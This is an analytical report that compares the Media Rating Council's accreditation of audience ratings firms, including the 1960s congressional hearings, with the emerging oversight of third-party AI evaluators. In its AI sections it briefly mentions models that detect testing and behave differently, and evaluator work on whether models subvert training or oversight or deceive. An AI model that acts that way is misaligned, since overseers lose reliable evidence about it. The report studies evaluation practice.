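# What the Oversight of Audience Ratings Suggests for Accrediting AI Evaluators

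## What do AI evaluators and audience ratings firms have in common?

Audience ratings firms estimate how many people watch or listen to a programme, and what sort of people they are. Broadcasters price advertising time by the size and make-up of the audience. Neither they nor the advertisers can observe that audience directly, so both rely on an outside firm's figures. In American television the dominant firm is Nielsen. Since the 1960s an industry body, the Media Rating Council (MRC), has commissioned audits of these firms' products and accredited the products that meet its standards.

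Third-party AI evaluation is younger and much less settled than audience ratings. An organisation outside the company that builds an AI model (the developer) tests the model, or checks the developer's claims about its safety, so that people who can do neither have evidence to rely on. Both trades share the basic difficulty that people have to trust results they did not see anyone produce.

Writers on AI evaluation have tended to draw precedents from fields other than audience ratings, which are a less obvious source. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, draw on financial services, education, public health and science. Unattributed parallels between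 ratings and AI are this report's own inferences from the records of both fields.

### What a ratings service produces

An audience ratings firm may sell several ratings services. Each service usually starts with a panel, a sample of households or people who let the firm record what they watch or hear. The firm then turns these records into a few standard numbers.

A programme's rating is the percentage of all television homes that tuned in. Its share is the percentage that tuned in among homes with a set on at the time. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, gives the example of a Super Bowl with a rating of 41.6 and a share of 69. Dividing the rating by the share gives the proportion of television homes with a set on, according to the glossary of CAB, a trade body for cable advertising. For that Super Bowl, the proportion was about 60 percent. A film shown at four in the morning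 could have a share of 30 but a rating below 1, because few homes have a set on at that hour.

The firm converts a rating, which is a percentage, into an audience size by multiplying it by a universe estimate, its estimate of how many homes or people of each kind exist. With 121 million television homes, a rating of 41.6 projects to about 50 million homes. If the universe estimate is 2 percent too high, every projection that uses it is also 2 percent too high, however good the panel is. Nielsen (2026) announced in August that it would adjust universe estimates based on 2024 survey data to reflect more recent behaviour.

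The industry calls a measurement a currency when buyers and sellers agree to trade on it. That status depends on agreement rather than accuracy, so a rival could have better figures and still not be used in contracts. The agreement can also shift. According to S&P Global, several US media companies set up a joint industry committee of buyers and sellers in January 2023 to certify alternatives to Nielsen.

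Audience ratings no longer rely on panels alone. *Who's Really Watching?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) describes Nielsen's current national television service as a combination of viewing data from more than 45 million households with a panel of more than 100,000 people. Front Office Sports puts the panel at about 42,000 homes. Though the panel is about a thousandth the size of the data set, it provides information about who is watching. Smriti Sharma of Comscore, a Nielsen competitor, told Slater-Robins that if a smart television is on for three hours, the data show exactly what was playing, but not whether a young adult watched alone, a family of four watched together, or somebody left the set running while cooking.

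### What an AI evaluator does

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as empirical work that finds out what a model or system can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. In practice, this covers different kinds of work.

A capability test gives the model tasks and counts how many it completes. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for instance, estimates how long a task a model can finish unaided, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to get the model to give help that the developer means to block, or to slip something past the developer's monitoring. In the remaining work, the evaluator reviews the argument and evidence for a developer's claim, such as "this model is unlikely to sabotage our research". Brundage and colleagues call this last activity verification, meaning confirming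 whether a specific claim is true, and keep "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of systems and of the organisations that run them. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) would organise the evaluator's whole job around such claims, with the evaluator trying to verify or falsify each one.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines one part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks of AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models'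 raw written reasoning.

By late 2026 evaluators had started to work inside the developers' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and manipulation. Government institutes also test models from outside. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and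 Innovation found problems before release that the developers then fixed.

### Five words for approval

People in both fields talk loosely about "certified" or "approved" measurers. Those words can refer to several quite different things, and the differences have legal consequences.

An audit examines whether an organisation does what its stated methods and the applicable standards require, and it produces a report. In *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie*, Ivie (2009), the head of the MRC, told Congress that the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited sample-based ratings services under contract to the MRC. The auditors tested areas such as recruitment, fieldwork and the calculation of ratings.

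Accreditation is an oversight body's decision, after reading an audit report, that a service meets its standards. Next TV reports in *iSpot's TV Ad Reporting System Earns Accreditation from Media Research Council* that the MRC accredited one system belonging to iSpot, a Nielsen competitor. The system identifies and logs the commercials that networks air. iSpot was still seeking accreditation for other parts of its audience business, which is normal. PPC Land explains that the MRC accredits specific metrics in a specific environment, so the phrase "an MRC-accredited company" can mislead. Roughly 110 products held accreditation in mid-2026.

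The other three words come from law, so far mostly AI law. Kalkar and colleagues survey the American bills, several of which use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for an outside body that a state recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate an organisation as an IVO once it has shown a state agency its expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register on a state list by 2029. Registration need not mean that anyone has judged an auditor's work, so customers may be wrong to take it as a sign of quality.

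Licensing is the strictest of the five, because no one may do the work without a licence. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act comes close to this. It would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months, which only an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce could carry out. Ohio's HB 628 uses the term more loosely, since it would create a *voluntary* licence. If a firm can keep evaluating without one, this is closer to what California calls designation.

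### Who plays which part

| Role | Audience ratings | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The measured party | Broadcasters, streaming services and other sellers of advertising | Developers, through their models and safety practices |
| The measurer | Nielsen, Comscore, iSpot | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio, Accenture |
| Who relies on the result | Sellers and buyers of advertising | Users, business customers, policymakers, investors, insurers, the public |
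| Who pays | Media companies, advertisers and agencies that buy the ratings | Developers in some cases, donors in others |
| Who checks the measurer | The MRC, through accounting firms | No settled body; California has created a state designation |

Broadcasters appear twice in the ratings column. A network buys the figures that set the price of its own airtime, so it would like them to be high. Advertisers buy the same figures and have good reason to object if they are too high. Both groups belong to the MRC. By Ivie's account, its board had about 115 members in 2009, including ABC, CBS, advertisers and agencies, while firms that produce ratings could not join. Customers with opposed interests can keep some watch on each other, which is probably part of why an industry committee could judge ratings firms effectively.

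AI evaluation has no equivalent of the advertiser, who pays for audience ratings and loses more money if they are wrong. The public relies on AI evaluations but doesn't pay for them. Developers decide whether to give evaluators access, and sometimes pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. Other evaluators rely on donations. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Insurers and large business customers might eventually take on the advertiser's role, and Brundage and colleagues expect both to want audits.

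The columns also match poorly because AI evaluators do two jobs that are separate in audience ratings. Nielsen measures audiences, and accountants working for the MRC examine Nielsen's methods. METR is in Nielsen's position when it runs tasks on a model, while Transluce is in the accountants' position when it goes through OpenAI's internal tests, with OpenAI as the ratings firm. Who checks the measurer therefore depends on whether the developer or the evaluator did the measuring, and a lesson from ratings may apply to one case but not the other.

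### Sampling error and bias

Ratings and test scores can both go wrong in two ways, and only one of them comes with a margin of error.

Sampling error is the luck of the draw. A firm that recruits a panel at random will by chance get slightly too many or too few homes that like a given programme. If a proportion *p* of a sample of *n* independent homes watched, the standard error of the rating is

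√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and about 1.96 standard errors on either side give the usual 95 percent margin. Take a rating of 20 percent from 1,100 homes. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,100), or 1.2 percentage points, and the margin is about 2.4 points. Across 121 million homes that is nearly 3 million either way. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many homes. (Real panels involve weighting and several viewers per home, so the simple formula is only a rough guide.)

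The same arithmetic applies to a capability test. A model that passes 70 percent of 200 independent tasks has a margin of about 6.4 points. A model that passes 75 percent of a separate set of 200 is not clearly better, because the margin on the difference is nearly 9 points. These margins assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks are 20 tasks in ten near-identical versions each, and the model either passes or fails all ten versions of a task, the effective *n* is 20 and the margin is about 20 points.

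Bias is error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Suppose half of all homes are older households, and 30 percent of them watch a programme, compared with 10 percent of other homes. The true rating is 20. If older households make up 70 percent of the panel and the firm doesn't correct for it, the expected rating is 24, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the range doesn't include the true rating. A panel a hundred times larger with the same skew would still give 24, but the margin would shrink to a quarter of a point, making the firm more confident in the wrong number.

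This problem occurs in practice. Among other changes in August 2026, Nielsen changed a machine-learning model that assigns ages and other traits to the households in its large data sets, so that the results would not skew artificially toward older residents. EBSCO, a reference publisher, counts unreturned paper diaries as a growing source of bias, because people who return their diaries may not watch the same things as people who don't.

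Test tasks can be just as unrepresentative. They may be tidier than real work, or may have appeared in the model's training data. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and Apollo Research cites its joint work with OpenAI showing that this awareness affects their behaviour. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask auditors to protect construct and ecological validity, roughly whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether its results hold in real conditions.

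A ratings firm such as Nielsen can compare its panel with a census, but nobody has a census of the tasks that people will give a model, so it is hard even to define a representative test. For safety, rare failures often matter more than average performance. If a model does nothing dangerous in 200 independent trials, the formula above wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate of dangerous responses is about 1.5 percent, or 15,000 in a million uses, before any allowance for bias.

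A published figure shows none of this, so outsiders ask to inspect the methods. The MRC requires ratings services to disclose their response rates and how they choose their samples. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for transparency about evaluators' methods and the access they had. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

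The comparison raises practical questions about certification, data access and conflicts of interest. If most readers can't judge a method, somebody has to decide which evaluators are competent, and whether approval covers a whole organisation or a single test. Inspectors can only catch a skew in material that the developer lets them see. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Even a developer can be uneasy about the conflict of interest in its own arrangement. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic, when announcing that it would pay Accenture, said pooled or government funding would be better.

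## Why did Congress leave ratings to an industry audit body?

Leaving ratings to an industry audit body seems to have been less Congress's decision than the usual account suggests. According to that account, given in the Media Rating Council's *History of MRC*, a congressional committee held hearings on ratings in the early 1960s and decided that industry self-regulation, with independent audits, was preferable to government intervention. The hearings then led to the Broadcast Rating Council, as the MRC was first called. But broadcasters proposed the Council in May 1963, eleven weeks into the hearings, and when the committee published its conclusions in January 1966, it was endorsing a body that already existed.

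### Complaints and a favourable review

Broadcasters were among the first to complain. Beville (1988), who joined NBC as a statistician in 1930, describes in *Audience Ratings* how station owners in the 1950s distrusted the ratings firms' techniques and sometimes their integrity. Rival services also produced very different results. In 1950 the manager of a San Francisco radio station took out a full-page advertisement proposing a test of whether either of two services measured radio audiences accurately. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), a trade association, formed a committee that designed a $140,000 study, but nothing came of it. The Advertising Research Foundation published recommended standards in 1954, but its plan for tests also failed.

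Broadcasters then turned to Congress. Senators questioned the heads of six ratings firms in a one-day session in June 1958 that Beville calls an educational briefing. Interest grew after the discovery that producers had rigged popular television quiz shows. Every producer who testified about the rigging said it was needed to get high ratings.

In March 1960 Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, asked the American Statistical Association to evaluate the firms' methods. William Madow of the Stanford Research Institute led the review, which appeared a year later. According to the trade weekly Broadcasting (1963), the Madow report found important sources of error in every service but judged that they were estimating ratings fairly well on average. Errors in national samples tended to cancel out, while some firms' sampling could cause significant errors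 in local ratings. The report's main recommendation was an industry office to research methods.

The report eased the pressure on the industry. Sponsor's *Washington Week* column said in 1961 that the report had seriously reduced the chances of a full congressional inquiry, and that Harris planned none. The industry began its large programme of research into methods only in 1963, after Harris had opened hearings.

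Madow's review also had a weakness that mattered later. According to *Chains of Gold* (Buzzard, 1990), a history of the ratings business, members of the Harris committee complained that the statisticians had spent only one day in each firm's office and had taken the firms' information at face value. A statistician can judge a sampling plan from a description, but needs interview records and time to find out whether anybody followed it.

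### The consent orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, had begun its own investigation in April 1960. It ended in consent orders with Nielsen, Pulse and the American Research Bureau (ARB). These settlements bound the firms without an admission that they had broken the law. Beville dates the orders to December 1962, and the FTC announced them on 3 January 1963. Television Digest (1963) traced them to the earlier Senate hearings, and the dates support that. Buzzard treats them as a result of the Harris hearings, which had not started when the orders were announced.

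The three firms agreed to stop presenting estimates as exact measurements. The FTC said Nielsen and Pulse had implied that their programme ratings were accurate to a tenth of one percent. All three had wrongly claimed to use probability samples, in which every household has a known chance of selection. Without such a sample, the standard formula for sampling error can't fully measure how reliable a rating is.

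The FTC's list of complaints, as Broadcasting printed it, also named particular practices. Pulse raised its figures for sets in use by 20 percent for morning programmes and 40 percent for later ones, with no research to justify either adjustment. Nielsen published radio audience figures that looked complete, although it didn't measure portable or transistor radios. ARB and Nielsen didn't disclose how many households had refused to take part.

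The remedy was mostly better labelling. ARB said it planned no changes to its sampling, fieldwork or processing. Nielsen said the effect was to add to its explanatory notes. The FTC's chairman wanted descriptions detailed enough for customers to judge the ratings themselves, which is reasonable if the descriptions are true.

### What the investigators found

Harris's subcommittee opened its hearings on 5 March 1963 and heard 30 days of testimony over the next eighteen months. Its staff had examined the firms' records, which Madow's committee had largely not done. Robert Richardson, the subcommittee's counsel, told Nielsen's executives that getting a sample size had taken eight hours in their office.

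The investigators' main example was Louisville, Kentucky. Nielsen's March 1962 television report for the city gave a sample of 205 homes, but the investigators found that the ratings rested on an average of about 123 usable homes, as Broadcasting reported on 1 April 1963. ARB used all 160 homes it claimed for its own Louisville survey. Nielsen's witnesses replied that the report described 205 as a gross figure, and that the difference between the two firms' samples was unimportant.

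For a rating of 20, the simple sampling formula gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points with 205 homes and 7 points with 123. Richardson's warning that a Nielsen rating of 20 could really be anywhere from 12 to 27 was roughly right for the smaller sample.

The subcommittee also examined tapes from Nielsen's meters, which recorded which station a set was tuned to. One Louisville radio had apparently played without a break for almost eight days. "The people in that house never sleep," said Representative John Moss. Nielsen's Henry Rahmel objected that the staff had picked the examples to make a point. He was partly right, because eleven meters in one city couldn't show how all of Nielsen's meters performed, although one congressman said they were a fair sample. Still, Nielsen adjusted other data to agree with its meters, so an error in the meters could spread to that data.

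In a confidential memo to Nielsen's chairman, Warren Cordell, the company's chief statistician, described government investigations as trying because the company preferred to keep outsiders from learning and publishing its "vital weaknesses". Cordell testified that he had been trying to persuade the chairman that the research needed improvement, and listed the weaknesses as unmeasured radios, small radio samples and delays in replacing old samples. It could be true both that the company wanted to hide these weaknesses and that Cordell wanted to fix them but had to make his case in terms of what outsiders might discover.

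Buzzard's account of the hearings adds problems that no reader could have found in a published report:

- Investigators showed Nielsen's officials the names of seventy families from its supposedly secret sample, which they had got from Nielsen's own field staff. Anyone with such a list could try to influence the ratings.
- Nielsen paid field staff according to how much usable film they collected. Many set the recording devices to receive only the stronger stations, which produced cleaner film and lost real listening.
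- In Louisville, Nielsen threw out radio diaries that accounted for 26 percent of the data credited to stations that didn't subscribe, against 5 percent for subscribers.

Some smaller firms did far worse. Videodex ended its national sample of 9,200 homes in 1958 but sold ABC a national study in 1959. It also used old diaries from a warehouse to produce figures for several markets at once. Conlan could not show that its fieldwork had taken place. Buzzard goes further and says that Conlan's staff was fictitious and that the firm issued reports without conducting surveys. Both firms closed after the hearings.

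### Law, prosecution or self-regulation

Congress could have regulated ratings directly. Broadcasting reported that by the end of March 1963 nearly every member of the subcommittee had said during the hearings that new laws were needed. Harris was considering a conference on a voluntary plan as a step before legislation. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had gone further in 1959. He told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, that the government should finance and oversee all ratings, but the FCC did not act on his proposal.

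Legal action under existing law had already begun, and it continued. A second FTC order, in November 1963, dealt with Nielsen's conduct towards competitors. According to Buzzard, it required Nielsen to license its meter patents royalty-free for four years and barred it from buying another audience measurement firm for ten years without the FTC's approval. Such orders could punish misconduct or open a market, but they didn't send anyone into the field to check future interviews.

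The industry had competing plans of its own. LeRoy Collins, the NAB's president, was preparing to tell broadcasters to stop buying ratings until the ratings improved. A Chicago advertising agency proposed an audit bureau like the one that checked newspaper and magazine circulation. Broadcasters, advertisers and agencies would have shared its costs, and the buyers of advertising would have held twelve of the eighteen seats on its board.

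Part of the case for self-regulation was distrust of federal regulation. John Crichton, who headed the advertising agencies' association, said in November 1963 that industry should police ratings, and pointed to the dubious record of federal regulation of railroads and airlines. He also admitted, Television Digest reported, that a substantial minority of agencies thought government intervention might be the only solution to broadcasting's problems, because they had lost confidence in broadcasters' ability to regulate themselves.

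The subcommittee's final report, House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Broadcast ratings* (1966), recommended against legislation, "at this time at least". In Beville's summary, it called effective regulation by the industry the best answer and put the burden mainly on broadcasters. The ratings firms might accept such a system "as a necessary evil", but probably wouldn't create one. The report made its recommendation conditional on continuing oversight by Congress and on the FTC and FCC still enforcing the law against deceptive practices.

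### Setting up the Council

On 23 May 1963 Collins and Donald McGannon, president of Westinghouse Broadcasting, outlined a plan for a council to audit and accredit ratings services and for a programme of research into methods. A month later Broadcasting announced on its cover that the new council was starting work.

The subcommittee's staff stayed closely involved. They met the NAB's representatives twice in one week in August, and each side looked at the other's proposed standards. The staff wanted to be sure that the Council was acting for the whole industry. Television Digest reported that Nielsen had by now applied for accreditation, so all the major firms had agreed to take part, although Conlan had not applied.

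This slow start explains why sources disagree about the founding year. MediaPost's *FTC Sidesteps Nielsen Role, Says It's Neither 'Deceptive' Nor 'Anticompetitive'* gives 1963. Beville says the Council began operating in 1964, though a note in his book dates it from 1962, which his own narrative rules out. On 30 December 1963, *Broadcasting* reported that the Council was newly incorporated and that Kenneth Baker, a media research consultant, would become its first executive director on 1 January. The Council was therefore founded in 1963 and began regular operations in 1964.

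Broadcasters founded the Council. The ratings firms agreed to pay for their own audits and passed the cost on to their customers. Advertising buyers got much less than the Chicago agency had proposed for them. Even in 1984, the members Beville lists were broadcasters, cable interests and organisations that sold or promoted their advertising. Advertisers and agencies had observers at board meetings and served on working committees. The mixed board of buyers and sellers that Ivie described in 2009 came later, so it can't explain how the Council worked at first.

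The Council adopted its first minimum standards in March 1964. Several of the rules that Sponsor (1964) printed closely match embarrassments from the hearings, though the pairing below is an inference.

| Problem in the hearings or FTC orders | Rule in 1964 |
|---|---|
| Conlan could not show that fieldwork had taken place | Keep records of interviewers' work for 12 months, and ask workers to sign certificates for each project |
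| A radio seemed to play for almost eight days | Question in writing any meter record of abnormally long use, such as all night |
| The Louisville report gave 205 homes, with about 123 usable | Record every failed attempt to get data, and every substitute household |
| Investigators obtained names from a secret sample | Keep respondents' names inside the firm, except for audits, Council hearings and approved research |
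| Firms presented estimates as exact | State the standard error, preferably on the report's front page |

Firms also had to make unpredictable spot checks on fieldwork and let the Council or its accountants inspect their procedures. The sample had to be "reasonably representative", but the fourteen operating rules set no minimum sample size or response rate. Buzzard repeats a remark, made at the time, that the Council measured "honesty, not sanity". Starting with honesty made sense after Videodex and Conlan, but a firm could comply by faithfully carrying out a poor method.

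Antitrust law was a further obstacle, since competing broadcasters were jointly setting terms for their suppliers. The network heads had raised antitrust concerns in August 1963 when they turned down Collins's proposal for a meeting on television advertising. The Justice Department reviewed the Council on antitrust grounds in July 1964, and the Council kept operating.

### How voluntary was it?

The threat of legislation probably explains most of the timing. The industry tried and failed to organise a test of ratings in the early 1950s, and it did little when the Madow report seemed to end the danger of an inquiry. Once the hearings began, it produced a plan in less than three months. Buzzard says that broadcasters acted to ward off regulation. When ARB and Nielsen raised prices to pay for larger local samples, some stations cancelled their subscriptions, then relented because of the threat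 of regulation and the lack of an alternative.

The government had its strongest hold over the ratings firms' customers, because stations needed a federal licence and the firms did not. On 13 June 1963, three weeks after Collins and McGannon presented their plan, the FCC announced that broadcasters must take reasonable precautions to ensure that the ratings they used were valid. It would consider any FTC orders on the subject when judging whether a station was operating in the public interest. A station owner who kept using a discredited service now risked the station's licence as well as its advertisers.

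Some evidence points the other way. Committee members talked about new laws, but Buzzard finds that the subcommittee had little interest in federal regulation or licensing, and Harris seems to have preferred the voluntary route early on. Public embarrassment also had its own effects. By late March, before any Council existed to require it, ARB was planning a dramatic increase in its sample sizes. Crichton claimed that the rising price of advertising would have forced a fresh look at ratings even without the hearings. That may be true, but rising prices had not produced an audit body in the previous decade.

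The ratings firms also had commercial reasons to join. A congressman put Nielsen's revenue for the previous year at $40 million, of which about $7 million came from broadcasting. Much of the rest came from auditing retail sales, for customers who also couldn't check the counts they paid for. If the hearings convinced those customers that Nielsen hid its weaknesses, its business could suffer well beyond television. Accreditation offered ARB and Nielsen a way to distinguish themselves from firms that had invented their data.

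So the industry chose the form of oversight, but it probably could not have chosen to have none. In its final report, the subcommittee credited the improvements of the previous three years "primarily, if not entirely" to its own work. The claim is self-serving, but the sequence of events mostly supports it. Accreditation remained voluntary, and in 2005 a U.S. Senate hearing was still considering a bill to make Nielsen accept changes required by the MRC's auditors.

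### Legislation and AI evaluators

AI developers and evaluators are now in a somewhat similar position, with some state laws passed and federal bills pending. The ratings history suggests that the prospect of a law can produce an oversight body quickly, but that work on it may stop if the prospect fades too soon. Harris kept his hearings open until September 1964, six months after the Council adopted its standards, and had the industry report on its progress. Legislators who want a voluntary scheme for AI evaluators could likewise keep a bill ready until the first audits are complete.

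Like Madow's statisticians, someone who reads only an AI evaluator's published method may approve a test that the evaluator ran badly or not at all. To catch this, an auditor would need the equivalent of the interview records used in the later investigation, such as complete logs of test runs, including failed runs and any that the evaluator left out of the results. The Council wrote its rules after investigators had shown where ratings went wrong. Rules for AI evaluators written before any such inquiry will involve more guesswork and will probably need revision.

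The founders' motives may be the hardest part to copy. Broadcasters were the party being measured, as AI developers are, but they had some reason to want a strict Council because a station loses advertising when a rival's rating is too high. A lenient safety test, however, could suit every developer at once. If developers founded an accreditation body to head off legislation, competition among them would give weaker protection against lax standards than it gave in broadcasting, and there would be a stronger case for giving outsiders real votes from the start.

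## How does a ratings service win accreditation?

A ratings firm gets a service accredited by paying outside accountants to examine its methods and then winning the approval of a board that includes its own customers. The firm has no vote on that board because companies that only produce ratings can't join the MRC.

### From application to vote

The Media Rating Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process* sets four conditions for applicants. A firm must supply complete information, comply with the MRC's Minimum Standards, accept an audit every year, and pay for the audits, including its own internal costs.

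A ratings service first discloses its method by answering a Media Rating Council (MRC) questionnaire and handing over its procedure manuals. Auditors later check whether it does what these documents describe. A newcomer can begin with a pre-audit, meant to find problems before the first full audit. According to the MRC's *Services Under Review* page, applicants may still be fixing what the auditors found after several audits. The process can take years. Cuende, which measures audiences for outdoor advertising, finished its pre-audit in August 2021, and its first full audit came up for review in March 2024. The Media Rating Council (2026) reported in July that Cuende had left the process without accreditation.

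Only the Media Rating Council (MRC) may select and engage the accountants who audit a ratings service, though the firm being audited pays them. This rule appears in an MRC board position, *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008), which also requires the accountants to be independent of the firm. It prevents a firm from dropping an auditor for being too strict. The accountants must normally give a formal opinion on whether the service complies with the standards. PPC Land puts the bill at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for large operations, and reports complaints that the cost favours established firms over small ones.

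Ivie told Congress that in 2009 Ernst & Young had a team that worked only on audits of media ratings. The auditors also examine any outside contractors that handle part of the ratings service's work. Their reports can run to 400 pages, and only the ratings service, the auditors and MRC members may see them.

The firm can reply to the findings in the report or in a separate letter. An audit committee of MRC members then goes through the draft with the auditor, hears a recommendation from the MRC's staff, and takes an advisory vote. The operating committee for that medium, such as radio or television, votes next, and the full board makes the final decision. Ivie, as executive director, adds his own assessment during this process. If he disagrees with the committees, he must call a board meeting to discuss the difference.

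Each membership carries one board seat and one vote. Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* puts the number of seats at about 170 and notes that one company can hold several memberships. Representatives may vote in an audit committee only if they attended the meeting where the auditor presented the findings. A member with a vested interest in a case may join the discussion but not vote. Being a customer of the ratings firm doesn't by itself count as a vested interest, since that would disqualify nearly everybody.

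Members' dues pay for the MRC's staff and meetings. In 2009 the standard rate was $12,500 a year, and organisations with revenue below $10 million paid half. The MRC charges the ratings firm only the direct cost of the audit, so it loses no income by denying a service accreditation.

A ratings service must renew its accreditation through a new audit every year, and a material change of method leads to another review. In December 2024, for instance, the board approved Nielsen's plan to add streaming data for Prime Video's *Thursday Night Football* to its national television panel service. The Media Rating Council (2025) listed that approval alongside the service's continued accreditation.

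### The Minimum Standards

Auditors apply the Media Rating Council's *Minimum Standards For Media Rating Research*. The standards date from March 1964, and the Council has revised them several times. The 2011 version has 38 numbered rules in three parts.

The first part, on ethics and operations, covers how a firm gathers and processes its data. The sample must reflect the target population "to a reasonable degree". Interviewers must know that someone will check their work, but the firm should try to keep them from learning when or where. The sample should exclude station employees and their households, because they might over-report their own station's programmes. A firm that weights or adjusts its data must do so consistently and be able to defend the procedure with evidence.

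The second part, on disclosure, is the longest. Each report must give the number of homes the firm first selected and the number that supplied usable data, information that Nielsen's customers in Louisville lacked in 1962. It must also give standard errors, explain them in plain terms, and name the main errors that don't come from sampling. The firm must keep its diaries and other raw records, including material it collected but didn't use, for at least eleven months. It must also document errors in its published figures and keep that record for two years. If it never told subscribers about an error, the record should give the reason.

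The third part, electronic delivery, concerns the software customers use to look up ratings. The software must prevent users from altering the raw data or identifying the people in the sample, and it must warn them when an estimate rests on too few responses to be reliable. Accreditation does not cover exported data, because neither the firm nor the auditor controls what happens to the data after a customer exports it.

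The first two parts cover changes of method. A firm may not experiment within a regular survey unless earlier tests suggest that the effect on the published audience figures will be minimal. It must warn subscribers in advance of any change that could significantly affect the results, and estimate the size of the effect. The MRC also offers a private review of proposed live tests by its staff and two board members, but the firm decides whether to go ahead.

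As in 1964, the rules set no minimum sample size or response rate. The members have to judge whether a response rate is good enough for the firm's method. According to the MRC's voluntary code of conduct, members base their votes on the audit report, their own professional judgement, the service's performance figures and its intended use, and no single vote sets a precedent. This flexibility lets one set of standards cover paper diaries, meters and online surveys, but a firm can't be sure beforehand what response rate will pass, and outsiders have trouble telling whether the members treated two firms alike.

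Some newer metrics have stricter definitions. The MRC counts a viewable impression of a standard web display ad when at least half of the ad's pixels are visible for one continuous second. An auditor can test a firm's count against that definition much more directly than they can test whether a panel is "reasonably" representative.

### What an audit can establish

In February, Ivie (2026) wrote to the research firm MRI-Simmons to confirm the MRC's continued accreditation of its national study. He wrote that accreditation indicates that the service complies with the Minimum Standards and with the procedures described in the firm's manuals and its answers to the MRC's questionnaire, but he did not say that the study's figures were correct.

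The Media Rating Council gives its first objective as securing measurement that is "valid, reliable and effective". It describes its audit system more narrowly, as a way to tell users whether measurement conforms to the council's criteria and procedures.

Suppose a firm selects 1,000 homes at random and 400 agree to take part. Of those 400, 100 watch a certain programme, so the firm reports a rating of 25. Of the 600 homes that refused, only 90 watch it, perhaps because people who dislike television also dislike television surveys. The true rating for all 1,000 homes is 19.

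An auditor could confirm that the firm drew the sample properly, recorded every refusal and calculated the rating correctly. The report could also meet the disclosure rules by stating that 400 of the 1,000 homes sampled agreed to take part and warning that people who refuse may differ from people who agree. The rating's margin of error would be about 4 points, so the stated range would run from roughly 21 to 29 and miss the true rating of 19. Nothing in the firm's records would show that figure, because the firm never learned what the other 600 homes watched.

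Somebody would have to find that out another way, such as through a special study of homes that refused. The MRC can push for such work. Its code commits participating firms to keep researching their own methods, and its auditors may have to validate a study that bears directly on accreditation. So the system allows for checking results against reality, but mostly through research that follows an audit.

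Some parts of the process allow a direct check. An auditor can play a known station near a meter and see what the meter records. The MRC can ask a firm to calculate a set of standard errors with the full formulas and compare them with the approximations in its reports. These checks catch faulty equipment and bad arithmetic, but a service can pass them all and still have the wrong mix of people in its panel.

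An audit of an AI evaluator would have the same limit. Auditors with complete logs could confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it reported and scored the answers by its published rules. But the audit wouldn't show whether a model that scored low on a test of dangerous skills lacks those skills, because the tasks may have measured them poorly or the evaluator may not have drawn out the model's best performance. An accreditation letter for an AI evaluation would need to be at least as specific as the one to MRI-Simmons, or readers could easily mistake approval of the procedure for a finding that the model is safe.

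### Outcomes, one product and market at a time

The board can grant accreditation, continue it, deny it, suspend it or revoke it. Firms can also step out of the process themselves.

| Status | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited | The board approves the service after an audit | Amazon's advertising platform, for three metrics on Alexa devices, May 2026 |
| Denied | The board turns down an unaccredited service | Nielsen's radio meters in 18 markets, third quarter of 2026 |
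| On hiatus | An accredited firm asks to leave the audit process for a time | Nielsen's radio diaries, from 23 June 2026 |
| Suspended | The board finds serious failings in an accredited service | Nielsen's national television service, 2021 |
| Revoked | The board ends the accreditation | Nielsen's radio meters in four markets, September 2026 |
| Withdrawn | An applicant gives up before a decision | VideoAmp, a Nielsen competitor, June 2026 |

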